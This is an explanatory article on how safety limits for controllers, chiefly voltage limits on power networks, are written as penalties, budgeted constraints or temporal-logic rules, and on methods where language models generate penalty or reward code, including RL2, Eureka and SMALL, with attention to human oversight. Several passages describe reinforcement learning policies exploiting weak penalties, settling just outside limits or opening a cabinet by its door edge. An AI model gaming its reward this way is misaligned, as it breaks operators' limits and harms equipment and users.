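# Automatically Generated Safety Penalties and Specifications in Control Systems, and Human Oversight of Them

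## Safety limits in automated control and the people who set them

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and chooses actions to keep it working as intended. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls, and the software that charges and discharges batteries on an electricity network. Each controller needs a safety specification, an explicit statement of what the system must never do or must always do. Engineers and operators (the people or organisations responsible for running the systems) used to write these specifications by hand. Software now does part of this work by writing penalty functions, inferring limits from recorded behaviour, and translating written requirements into formal rules.

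How well an operator can check a specification depends on its form. The control literature commonly uses three forms: a penalty subtracted from a score, a constraint with a budget, and a rule in a formal language for statements about time. The same limit can be written in any of them, but its meaning changes slightly with the form.

### A local network and its voltages

In a local electricity network, which carries power from a substation to homes and businesses, engineers express voltages as fractions of the nominal value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives 5% as the usual allowance, so the voltage at every connection point, or bus, must stay between 0.95 and 1.05. Heavy demand at night can pull the voltage at the end of a line below that range, and rooftop solar panels can push current back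 up the line and raise the voltage above it. The controller can counter both with batteries, switched capacitors, and the inverters that connect the solar panels.

People still do much of this kind of work on the larger transmission grid. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), control-room staff watch the system continuously and must respect three limits: lines must not overheat, voltages must stay in a safe range, and generation must match demand. Simulating the options takes a lot of computation, so staff often rely on experience instead.

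Reinforcement learning is one way to automate such decisions. A program observes the state of the network, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps measurements to actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time. The policy here is usually a neural network.

The reward for a network operator is easy to write. *RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative of the operating cost, and the benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) uses the negative of the power lost in the lines. Neither reward includes voltage. In the benchmark's 33-bus task, lowering the losses often pushes voltages towards the edges of the allowed band, so training a policy on the reward alone can encourage voltages the operator does not want.

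### Limits as penalties

The usual remedy is to subtract something when a limit is broken. Yang and colleagues write the reward that the policy actually receives as

r′ = w₀·r − (w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + w_N·c_N)

where r is the original reward, each c is a penalty function for one kind of limit (voltage, say, or line loading), and each w is a weight. The penalty function determines how the cost grows with the violation. The penalty weight sets how much that cost counts against money or efficiency.

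Penalty functions come in several shapes. In the table below, d is how far a voltage v lies outside the band, so a bus at 0.93 has d = 0.02.

| Shape | Penalty for one bus | At 0.96 | At 0.93 | At 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 1 if outside the band, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute | d | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Squared | d² | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −ln(v − 0.95) − ln(1.05 − v) | 7.01 | undefined | undefined |

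A count is easy to explain, but it penalizes 0.949 as much as 0.80 and gives the learning program no signal that 0.94 is better than 0.91. The squared penalty is large for large excursions and very small for small ones. Its slope is zero at the limit, so a policy that gains something by crossing the limit will tend to settle slightly outside it, whatever the weight. The logarithmic barrier applies inside the band. It rises without bound as the voltage nears 0.95 or 1.05, and it is undefined at and beyond those limits because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. An untrained policy will constantly leave the band, so the designer has to decide what the penalty should be there, a choice that is easy to overlook because the formula looks complete.

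Some designers also penalize deviations inside the band. Wang and colleagues measured their absolute and squared penalties from 1.00, so a voltage of 0.93 has an absolute penalty of 0.07 and, before any scaling, a squared penalty of 0.0049. They added a "bowl" shape, steep outside the band and gentle near nominal, because the absolute penalty makes inverters work hard to correct voltages that are already acceptable. Then they trained seven learning algorithms with each shape on three simulated networks. The absolute shape performed best on the 33-bus network and the bowl on the 141-bus network. The squared shape was worst on both of those but best on the 322-bus network, where it had the best voltage control and the lowest losses. An engineer therefore can't assume that a penalty that works well on one network will work well on another, even when the limits are identical.

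The weights are even harder to judge, because their effect depends on the shape of the penalty, how it is averaged and the units of the reward. Suppose that letting one bus sag to 0.93, which is 0.02 below the limit, saves 3 euros per time step, and that the reward counts euros with a weight of 1. With the absolute penalty, the violation is profitable at any weight below 150, since 150 × 0.02 = 3. The break-even weight is 7,500 with the squared penalty and 3 with the count. Yang and colleagues also average the voltage penalty over all buses, so on a 33-bus network with no other violations, the break-even weight for the absolute penalty rises to 4,950. A weight of 1,000 could therefore be severe or too low to deter the violation.

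*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes how too small a penalty weight leaves violations in place, while too large a weight makes the policy overly conservative and discourages exploration. Raising the weight until violations stop might therefore produce a policy that cycles the batteries all day to hold voltages near 1.00 per unit when 0.96 would be acceptable.

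Trial and error is slow because each trial is a training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a neural network restricted to half of its parameters. Finding one acceptable weight took seven complete runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. This was the simplest form of the problem, with a single requirement and an easily measured target. With several limits, the designer has to choose several weights together. For new network operators without specialists in both power systems and machine learning, Yang and colleagues consider this expensive enough to justify handing the design of the penalties to a language model.

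Tuning is sometimes less delicate. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses weights of 1,000 for both voltage and line-loading violations, and 1,000,000 for cases in which the power-flow calculation finds no solution. Changing the ratio between the first two weights reduced violations of whichever limit weighed more, as expected, but both kinds stayed rare at every ratio tested. This is reassuring about the balance between two safety limits, but it is much less evidence about the balance between safety and cost, which is the source of profitable violations.

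### Limits as constraints with a budget

A designer can avoid choosing the weight by stating how much violation is permitted. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a separate safety cost c and a budget. The policy must maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below the budget.

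*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a voltage cost of max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0), summed over the buses. At a voltage of 0.93 this is 0.02, the same as the absolute penalty above. But the operator now specifies a level of violation, and the training procedure searches for the weight.

It does so with a Lagrange multiplier, which is best understood as a penalty weight that adjusts itself. In the version that Akter and Nazaripouya use, training repeats the update

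new weight = old weight + step size × (measured cost − budget)

and keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. Say the weight is 50, the step size 1,000 and the budget 0.001. If the average cost comes out at 0.004, the weight rises by 3. If the cost later falls to 0.0005, the weight drops by half a point and the policy can pay more attention to losses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violation, and warns that the price and the policy can chase each other in circles. The price climbs while violations persist, overshoots, makes the policy timid, and sinks again. Some variants borrow damping terms from classical control to calm this down.

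Someone must still choose a step size, but a wider range of values works. In a classification task, Ramirez and colleagues found that the multiplier reached the required level with step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight on the same grid of values did. They also give a small example in which no fixed weight can work. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most 0.5, and the right answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + w·sin x instead gives π/2 for every weight below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which keeps sin x well below the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Their objection applies to weights placed on the limited quantity itself, not to penalties that begin only where the limit is broken, like the first three in the table.

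The results on voltage are more modest than the theory. Akter and Nazaripouya tested trained policies on a simulated 13-bus network over 50 episodes of 24 control intervals. A standard policy left 0.49% of voltage readings outside the band, and adding the multiplier reduced this to 0.41%. Losses rose by nearly 8%, and the largest deviation from nominal grew from 0.058 to 0.061. One test network proves little, but the increase in the largest deviation is notable because a budget on total cost does not control individual deviations.

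A bus that sits at 0.949 all day has an average cost of 0.001, and so does a bus that stays within the band for 99 readings and drops to 0.85 on the hundredth. Both meet a budget of 0.001, but an operator would hardly consider them equally safe. Su and colleagues distinguish cumulative constraints like this one from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, and observe that most limits in power systems are instantaneous. They also class penalties and multipliers as methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. A guarantee requires another mechanism, such as a runtime safety filter that checks each action before it takes effect.

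### Limits as rules over time

The third form specifies exactly when a condition has to hold. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) explains that STL suits grid codes, the technical rules for equipment connected to the grid, because both are structured as numerical thresholds with deadlines.

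The building block of STL is a predicate, a comparison such as v − 0.95 ≥ 0. Formulas join predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that carry a time window. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define them in a way that translates easily to the network:

- Always, written G: "For the next 24 hours, the voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05."
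- Eventually, written F: "At some moment in the next 10 minutes, the voltage is back in the band."
- Until, written U: "The battery keeps discharging until the voltage is above 0.95, and that happens within 5 minutes."

"Eventually" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because the rule is satisfied even if the voltage enters the band for an instant and leaves again. An operator who wants the voltage to return and stay has to nest "always" inside "eventually", so that the rule requires the voltage to be back in the band within 10 minutes and to remain there for the following hour.

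STL also measures robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies a rule, which is negative when the rule is broken. For the voltage band, the margin at one moment is the distance to the nearer limit. Four readings of 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 have margins of 0.02, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03. "Always" takes the smallest, so its robustness is −0.02, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.03. "Until" combines the two by taking the worst margin up to each moment when the second condition might come true, then keeping the best of those results. An "always" rule can therefore have a robustness of −0.02 whether one reading was bad or the whole day was, which is the opposite limitation to that of the averaged budget.

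*Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki, 2026) combines several engineering requirements in a short "until" rule for a simulated aircraft power converter that should deliver 270 volts. After a surge, the input current must keep an amplitude of at least 40 amperes until the average voltage returns to 280 volts or below, which it must do within two supply cycles, or 5 milliseconds. The voltage requirement follows a military standard for aircraft power. The paper cites no standard for the 40-ampere floor, but explains that a sudden drop in current harms the source. In a simulated 30-volt surge, a controller without the rule left the voltage too high for more than 5 milliseconds, while the controllers with the rule met the deadline.

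A person approving this rule could easily miss two details. First, the robustness compares amperes with volts, so a margin of 5 may mean five amperes or five volts to spare, and rescaling either quantity can change which one determines the margin. Second, definitions of "until" differ. Hirose and colleagues require the current to be high enough up to and including the instant the voltage recovers, while the definition that Tumova and colleagues give requires this only before that instant. The difference will rarely matter for a battery on a local network, but it could matter in a converter that takes one averaged reading per cycle and has two cycles to recover.

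### Five oversight tasks

Several people usually make these decisions. Their work divides into five tasks, which require different knowledge and often fall to different organisations.

Stating the requirement means saying what must not happen, in terms that the people responsible accept. For the network, that includes the band, the buses it covers, how long an excursion may last, and which limit takes priority when two conflict. Such conflicts are common. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids them to cross a solid double white line. A badly parked car can make it impossible to obey both, and no formula determines which rule should yield.

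Approving the formal version means confirming that the penalty, budget or formula matches the requirement. The form matters because people can check, report and contest a stated level, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, whereas lowering a penalty weight can relax a requirement while looking like routine tuning. Approval also covers the model behind the specification. A mathematical proof that a controller obeys a rule holds for the model of the network, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out, and the real network may differ.

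Monitoring means watching the running system for broken limits and for dangers that the specification leaves out, such as an overheating line when the only rule concerns voltage. Intervening means overriding the controller, or taking it out of service, when its actions look wrong. Studies of intervention need careful reading because the "human" in them may be software. Akter and Nazaripouya's full method, which adds what they call human guidance during training, had no violations in the test described above. That guidance came from an algorithm that imitates an operator's reasoning, so the result is evidence about the algorithm and very little evidence of what a tired person in a control room would do.

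Revising means changing the specification when the network, the equipment or the standard changes. If the operator widens the band to 0.94, a controller that plans against an explicit limit may need only a new number. A policy that learned the old limit through a penalty has no such number to edit, so the designer has to change the penalty, retrain the policy and resubmit it for approval.

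## Generating penalty functions with a language model

A penalty function for voltage takes only a few lines of code, and most of the work is tuning it by trial and error. RL2, the method that Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in December 2024, uses a large language model to do this tuning. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text or code in response to written instructions (a prompt).

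The language model writes the penalty functions but never controls the network. A separate reinforcement learning program uses the functions to train a policy. The language model then receives the test results and writes new functions.

### One round of RL2

The opening prompt tells the model to act as an expert in power systems and reinforcement learning, describes the network, and states the task and the numerical limits. For the smaller of the two test networks, the limits were a voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 and a line capacity of 5 megavolt-amperes. The prompt also specifies the output format and requires simple functions. Yang and colleagues ask for simplicity to avoid hallucination, which is plausible but wrong output from a language model. Simpler functions should also be easier for people to read.

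The language model returns two Python functions, one that computes a penalty from a bus voltage and one that computes a penalty from the power flowing through a line. Neither has a separate penalty weight. If the code returns 5,000 times the distance outside the band, the weight is 5,000. The language model therefore sets the severity of the penalty through the code it generates, and the operator sets only the weight on operating cost.

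Before training starts, a self-check runs the code to make sure it works. It then feeds in a list of voltages and line flows and checks that the penalty grows as the violation gets worse. If either check fails, the language model writes new functions.

The functions then go into a simulator, where the policy learns to run two diesel generators, two solar plants and two batteries. Training lasts 500 episodes, each a simulated day of 96 fifteen-minute steps. Afterwards the program tests the policy on one "typical day" and counts the violations. It labels the penalty functions "bad" if the count exceeds a threshold and "good" otherwise.

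A feedback prompt gives the language model this label, the current functions, the final training reward, and the day's operating cost and violation figures. It also suggests how to reason through the redesign step by step. In the run that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the first functions were too weak. The model tried several shapes, chose a piecewise polynomial (different formulas for different ranges of violation), then adjusted the numbers to balance cost against safety.

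The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the label, and the published algorithm returns the functions and policy from the last round. It doesn't compare the rounds and keep the best, so a later round could replace a good pair of functions with a worse one.

### Results on two simulated networks

Yang and colleagues tested RL2 on standard 33-bus and 69-bus networks, running each experiment five times with different random seeds. Their voltage violation rate is the share of buses outside the band, averaged over the 96 steps of the typical day. Multiplying this rate by 96 and by the number of buses gives the number of bus-steps, each of which is one bus outside the band for 15 minutes. The optimiser in the table is a conventional mathematical program that works from a full model of the network, and its cost is used as the theoretical best.

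| Network | Source of the result | Operating cost | Violation rate | Bus-steps outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-bus | First functions | 15.04 | 0.085 | 269 |
| 33-bus | Intermediate functions | 14.87 | 0.0439 | 139 |
| 33-bus | Final functions | 15.12 | 0.00139 | 4.4 |
| 33-bus | Optimiser | 11.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 69-bus | First functions | 25.73 | 0.0453 | 300 |
| 69-bus | Intermediate functions | 26.99 | 0.0363 | 240 |
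| 69-bus | Final functions | 30.38 | 0.00112 | 7.4 |
| 69-bus | Optimiser | 24.11 | 0 | 0 |

Violations fell by about 98% on both networks. The remaining violations are equivalent to one bus being outside the band that day for a little over an hour on the 33-bus network and a little under two hours on the 69-bus network.

Between the first and final functions, the operating cost rose by 0.5% on the 33-bus network and by 18% on the 69-bus network. The larger rise is hard to reconcile with the "little higher" cost that Yang and colleagues describe. Both final policies also cost over a quarter more than the optimiser's schedule, which breaks no voltage limits. Safety alone therefore does not explain the extra cost on the 69-bus network, since a cheaper and safer schedule exists that the trained policy did not find. Yang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because the optimiser needs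 a detailed model and a new calculation whenever conditions change, while a trained policy responds directly to measurements.

The results also varied considerably around the averages. On the 33-bus network, the standard deviation of the final violation rate was 0.00132, nearly as large as the average rate. Even with penalties from the same process, one trained policy might have almost no violations and another twice the average.

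### How far the results can be trusted

At each redesign in RL2, the language model rewrites the functions in response to violations on the typical day, and the final results in the table come from that same day. The reported rates therefore measure how well the process fitted one day. Results may well be worse on other days, especially atypical ones, such as a freezing evening with heavy demand or a sunny holiday when factories are closed.

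Later work on robots suggests that this is a practical concern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, built a system that generates rewards from reusable components, then removed its main mechanisms one at a time. The reduced versions often produced rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test. In the full system, the reward that scored highest during the search also did best in the test on all three tasks examined.

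The RL2 study also lacks a comparison with standard penalties. Yang and colleagues compare the final functions with the language model's earlier attempts and with the optimiser, but they do not train a policy with an ordinary squared penalty and a weight chosen by an engineer, or with the self-adjusting weight of a Lagrange multiplier. The results therefore show that feedback improves the language model's functions, but not that those functions are better than what a competent engineer would have written quickly.

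Yang and colleagues write that RL2 significantly reduces operator intervention, but they don't report operator time with or without the method, so they don't show how much time it would save. Someone still has to describe the network, build the simulator, and choose the typical day and the threshold. This may be quick for an operator who already has a working simulator, but otherwise building one could easily take longer than writing the penalties.

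The self-check gives little protection against a weak penalty. The first functions for the 33-bus network had to pass it before training, but still led to 269 bus-steps outside the band. In the earlier 33-bus example, the penalty needed a weight of nearly 5,000 to deter the violation, but a weight of 10 would also pass the self-check because the penalty would still grow with the violation.

The feedback includes rates and counts but, like a penalty that counts violations, does not measure how deep the violations are. The generated penalties may still be larger for deeper violations, but an operator reading the results cannot tell whether the violations in the remaining 4.4 bus-steps were trivial or dangerous.

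### Origins in robotics

RL2 closely resembles methods that robotics researchers introduced in the autumn of 2023. These methods generate the whole reward, which is harder to write for a robot than for a network operator trying to minimize an electricity bill. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

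*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which a language model writes reward code from a goal that a user types, such as "push the chair to the marked position". An expert first describes the robot and its surroundings as Python classes, which define the quantities the code can use. Running the generated code and returning any error messages to the model cut the share of faulty code from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with the generated rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better.

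With Text2Reward, a person no longer has to write the reward but still checks the robot's behavior. After each round of training, the user watches a video of the robot and comments in ordinary language. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the first policy put it upside down. The user corrected the position of its torso in one sentence, and the model wrote new code that produced the intended posture. Xie and colleagues also describe a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door, which achieves the goal but could damage the furniture and the robot. A user who sees this can tell the model to use the handle.

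The feedback in these experiments came from the researchers, who acted as ordinary users and looked only at the videos and learning curves. It worked well for visible mistakes. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the model started from a related expert example, and by less when it started without one. Video would be less useful for judging voltage, because a substation looks much the same at 0.96 and 0.93. An operator would need plots and counts, and would need to know what to look for in them.

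Eureka replaced the viewer with a numerical score and a much larger search. The language model reads the part of the simulator's code that defines the available measurements, then writes 16 candidate rewards. The program trains a policy with each working candidate and scores it with a fitness function, a human-supplied measure of task success. The model then receives the best candidate, along with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 variations. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, producing up to 400 candidates for each task.

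Drawing many candidates compensates for unreliable code. If each candidate independently had a 70% chance of failing to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In the experiments, the first batch always contained at least one working candidate. The final rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues kept the training settings that suited the expert rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the experts.

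Eureka doesn't need a person to write the reward or watch the videos. It still needs a task description, access to the simulator's code and, above all, a fitness function. The fitness function matters for safety because the search keeps whichever reward scores best on it. If the fitness function for a robot arm measures only whether the drawer opens, the selection does not penalize a reward that produces violent movements. RL2's violation threshold has the same role, and the same weakness if it omits a hazard.

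### Removing the human score

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to do without the fitness function. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the machine and a one-sentence objective. One set of prompts produces the candidate rewards. A second set instructs a language model to work out what counts as good performance, propose a measure of it, and write code to calculate it. Three of these evaluators, generated separately, then vote on the best candidate.

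Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole search ten times on each of five simulated tasks and retrained policies with each resulting reward, using four random seeds that the search had not used. They scored the policies with their own measures, which they had kept out of the search.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, mean squared angle (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
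| Hovering drone, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid robot, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Robot arm, share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average generated reward was worse than the hand-written one on every task. Eureka's average was also worse in the same experiments, with the same small language model. The best of ten runs did better than the hand-written reward on four of the five tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls used their human-defined measures to identify it. An operator who runs the system once should therefore expect a reward worse than the hand-written one. Picking the best of ten runs requires a human-defined measure, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

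Supplying the measures during the search also helped. The drone's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and the four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost as fast as with the hand-written reward.

LEARN-Opt also removes the simulator's source code as an input, but some of that work moved into writing the system descriptions. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote these by adapting public documentation and consulting the source code themselves. The quality of the descriptions seems to matter a great deal. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's near-total failure on the drawer task to a mismatch between the objective and the information in the code it received.

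Generating the measure from the same description as the reward carries an additional risk for safety penalties. If the description of a network doesn't mention that lines can overheat, the language model may leave line loading out of both the penalty and the test. All three evaluators could then agree on a policy that burns out a cable. A separately written measure might reveal the omission.

### Searching more candidates

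Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, kept the human score and changed the search. Eureka builds each round on the single best candidate so far, which can trap it in a mediocre design. RF-Agent stores every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a line of successive revisions, and chooses which one to extend with the score

value + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1) / n) + self-assessment)

Here "value" reflects the best results found along that branch, scaled to between 0 and 1, N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The square-root term gives a larger bonus to branches with fewer visits. If the parent has had 20 visits, a branch with two visits gets a bonus of 1.74 and a branch with ten gets 0.78. The self-assessment is the language model's estimate of whether a candidate could lead to expert performance. It helps early in the search, when almost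 every policy scores zero. The factor λ shrinks during the search, so measured results gradually outweigh the self-assessment.

The language model might extend a branch by changing the structure of a reward, adjusting only its weights, borrowing parts from other successful candidates, reasoning about the branch's history, or trying something deliberately different. On seven tasks with a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka averaged 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the bare task score and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. With the larger GPT-4o, RF-Agent scored 2.68 and Eureka scored 2.00.

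As with Eureka, a person still has to supply the evaluation measure, the task description and the code for the measurements. The amount of computation grows, since each candidate needs its own training run. Gao and colleagues allowed 80 candidates for the simpler tasks and 512 for the two-handed manipulation tasks, and they acknowledge the computation required as a limitation.

The advantage of the tree search may also depend on the language model. Liu and colleagues reran RF-Agent and Eureka with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RF-Agent again led on the seven simpler tasks, by 2.63 to 2.14, but Eureka was slightly ahead on ten two-handed tasks, with an average success rate of 0.664 against 0.651. Their own method, MLREF, had the best average in both groups but came first on only two of the ten two-handed tasks. Because the differences are so uneven, an operator has little reason to choose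 a method by its average ranking on robot benchmarks.

MLREF builds each reward as a weighted sum of components. It sets the weights by combining the language model's suggestions with the measured correlation between each component and the policy's performance during training. When Liu and colleagues had the language model set the weights alone, average performance on three robot tasks fell to 64% of the full system's. RL2 also has the language model set the penalty weights alone, guided only by test results. The robot tasks are too different from a power network to predict the size of the loss there, but the result suggests that the weights deserve at least as much scrutiny as the shape of the function.

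### Penalties from written rules

All the methods so far produce code that a person can read. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method, SMALL, that turns a written rule into a penalty without producing a formula for the limit. SMALL trains several robots or vehicles at once to follow rules such as avoiding blue circles on the floor or obeying parts of the UK Highway Code.

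A language model first condenses the rule into one clear sentence. Another program describes each robot's surroundings in words, for example that a hazard lies three metres to the north. An encoder turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are similar. A small language model then reads the rule and the description and decides whether the robot is breaking the rule. The penalty is

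c = v × max(0, s)

where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and s is a score that rises with the similarity between the two texts. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to weigh this penalty against the reward.

In a task with two four-legged robots, the true violation cost fell from 22.4 with a standard method to 5.8 with SMALL, while the reward fell from 12.5 to 11.6. Replacing the embedding of the rule with random numbers raised the cost to 34.5, which is good evidence that the content of the rule matters. Removing the language model's yes-or-no decision lowered the cost from 5.8 to 4.8, but it also lowered the reward from 11.6 to 5.1 because the robots became too cautious to do much.

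These figures compare a learned penalty with no penalty, because the standard method received the rule as an input but had no penalty for breaking it. A comparison with a hand-written cost function would better show what an operator gives up by using SMALL, but Wang and colleagues do not include one. They averaged the results over three seeds and state that SMALL reduces violations but does not eliminate them or guarantee safety.

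SMALL removes the numerical cost function, but people still write the rules, set the violation budget, and supply the examples that guide the summaries. They also hand-build the program that describes the surroundings in words. Removing this program reduced the reward to 7.9 and raised the cost to 9.6. Wang and colleagues call the program brittle because a new sensor or a change in the format of the measurements can break it.

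The form of the penalty is a problem for voltage limits because the score s measures how relevant a situation is to the rule, and nothing in the formula makes s grow with the severity of the violation. Voltages of 0.94 and 0.85 could receive similar penalties, or the milder violation could even receive the larger one. RL2's self-check would catch this in a generated function, but an operator of SMALL would have to test the combined output of two language models on many examples to find where the limit effectively lies.

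### Advice during training

A language model can also influence a policy without changing the penalty. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a transmission grid, where a controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations. There are tens of thousands of possible switching actions, so a policy that explores at random wastes much of its training on bad ones.

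Every 200 training steps, the program picks out past actions that earned a low reward and describes each situation to a language model, including the overloaded lines, the abnormal voltages and the action taken. The model proposes a different action. A simulator carries out the proposal and calculates its consequences, and the program adds the result to the policy's store of experience alongside the original. The program discards invalid proposals. Using a simulator is a sensible safeguard because it prevents the language model from making up a good outcome for a bad proposal.

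On a 118-bus grid, the method had the lowest rates of overload and voltage violation among the five tested. Lines were overloaded in 0.42% of time steps, compared with 0.94% for a method that replaced the language model with a simple physical rule for finding corrective actions. On a 36-bus grid, the physical rule had fewer overloads, at 0.45% compared with 0.82% for the language model. It had more voltage violations there, and its simulated grid collapsed in about half the time, but its combined safety score was better. On a small grid, an operator concerned mainly with overloads might not need a language model.

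Using the language model's advice increased training time from about 5 hours to 35, and the graphics memory required from about 16 to 80 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues note that these increases affect only training, because the finished policy runs without the language model. But an operator who has to retrain whenever the grid changes would need the extra time and memory each time.

With this method, people no longer write rules by hand for steering exploration. They still define the safety cost, choose its weights, and set the reward threshold that determines which past actions are bad enough to send for advice. A threshold of 0.3 worked best, while 0.1 triggered too little advice and 0.5 or more made training unstable.

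Zhang and colleagues weight voltage violations at 0.9 and overloads at 0.1 in the training cost, but reverse these weights in the safety score they use to compare the methods. One set of weights may be a misprint. If both are correct, they trained the policy with more weight on voltage violations than on overloads, then evaluated it with the opposite priority.

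## Inferring safety limits from demonstrations and human feedback

The methods in the previous section all start from a limit that someone has already put into words or numbers, but some limits are never stated this way. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it. A good driver recognises such terrain but would struggle to write a formula for it. Inverse constraint learning is meant to recover limits like this from recordings of safe behaviour.

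### The learning loop

The method needs the reward for each task and recordings of an expert completing it safely. It needs the reward because it can detect a limit only where the expert gave up reward to stay within it. In the earlier voltage example, a policy trained on operating cost alone would let a bus sag to 0.93 to save money. If the network's records never show a voltage below 0.95, the human operators gave up that saving, and the method infers that 0.93 is forbidden.

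The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a policy for each task to collect as much reward as possible, with no limits at first.
2. Compare the states these policies visit with the states in the expert's recordings.
3. Assign a high cost to states that the policies visit and the expert avoids.
4. Retrain the policies under this cost, and go back to step 2.

Qadri and colleagues write it as an optimisation with two levels. After n rounds on K tasks, the levels are

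outer: ĉ = the cost function c that maximises the average of J(π_k,i , c) − J(π_k^E , c) over tasks k = 1…K and rounds i = 1…n

inner: π_k,n = the policy π that maximises J(π, r_k) subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f along the path that policy π takes, r_k is the reward for task k, π_k^E is the expert's policy and δ is a small allowance. The inner level is the constrained problem from the first section, except that the cost function is now a guess. The outer level improves the guess by searching for the cost function that makes the trained policies' total cost as high as possible and the expert's as low as possible. In practice, the cost function is a classifier that learns to tell the policies' states from the expert's.

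The loop takes a lot of computation because every round includes a complete training run for every task. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 tasks for this reason.

### Failure and the point of no return

Qadri and colleagues prove that the loop recovers a larger set of states than the limit the expert had in mind, such as the position of a tree. That limit corresponds to what control engineers call the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching the tree. The loop recovers the backward reachable tube, which also includes states from which no action can guarantee that the system avoids the failure set, such as a car one metre from the tree at motorway speed.

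Recordings of safe behaviour can't show whether an expert is trying to avoid the tree or the whole tube. Entering the tube leads to the tree, so an expert who only wants to avoid the tree must also stay out of the tube. Staying out of the tube also avoids the tree, since the tube contains it. The best policies are therefore the same under either rule.

The second part of the proof shows what the classifier does with such recordings. For each state s, the ideal classifier computes

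ĉ(s) = log(how often the trained policy visits s ÷ how often the expert visits s)

The expert never visits states inside the tube, so the cost there is infinite. The cost is finite everywhere else, so the forbidden region is exactly the tube. This result requires the expert to visit every safe state at least occasionally, which Qadri and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee, although recordings from many different tasks help. The proof also assumes that a system inside the tube is certain to fail, but by the formal definition, failure there is unavoidable only under the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. A lucky expert could pass through part of the tube unharmed, and the recording would then count as evidence that those states are safe.

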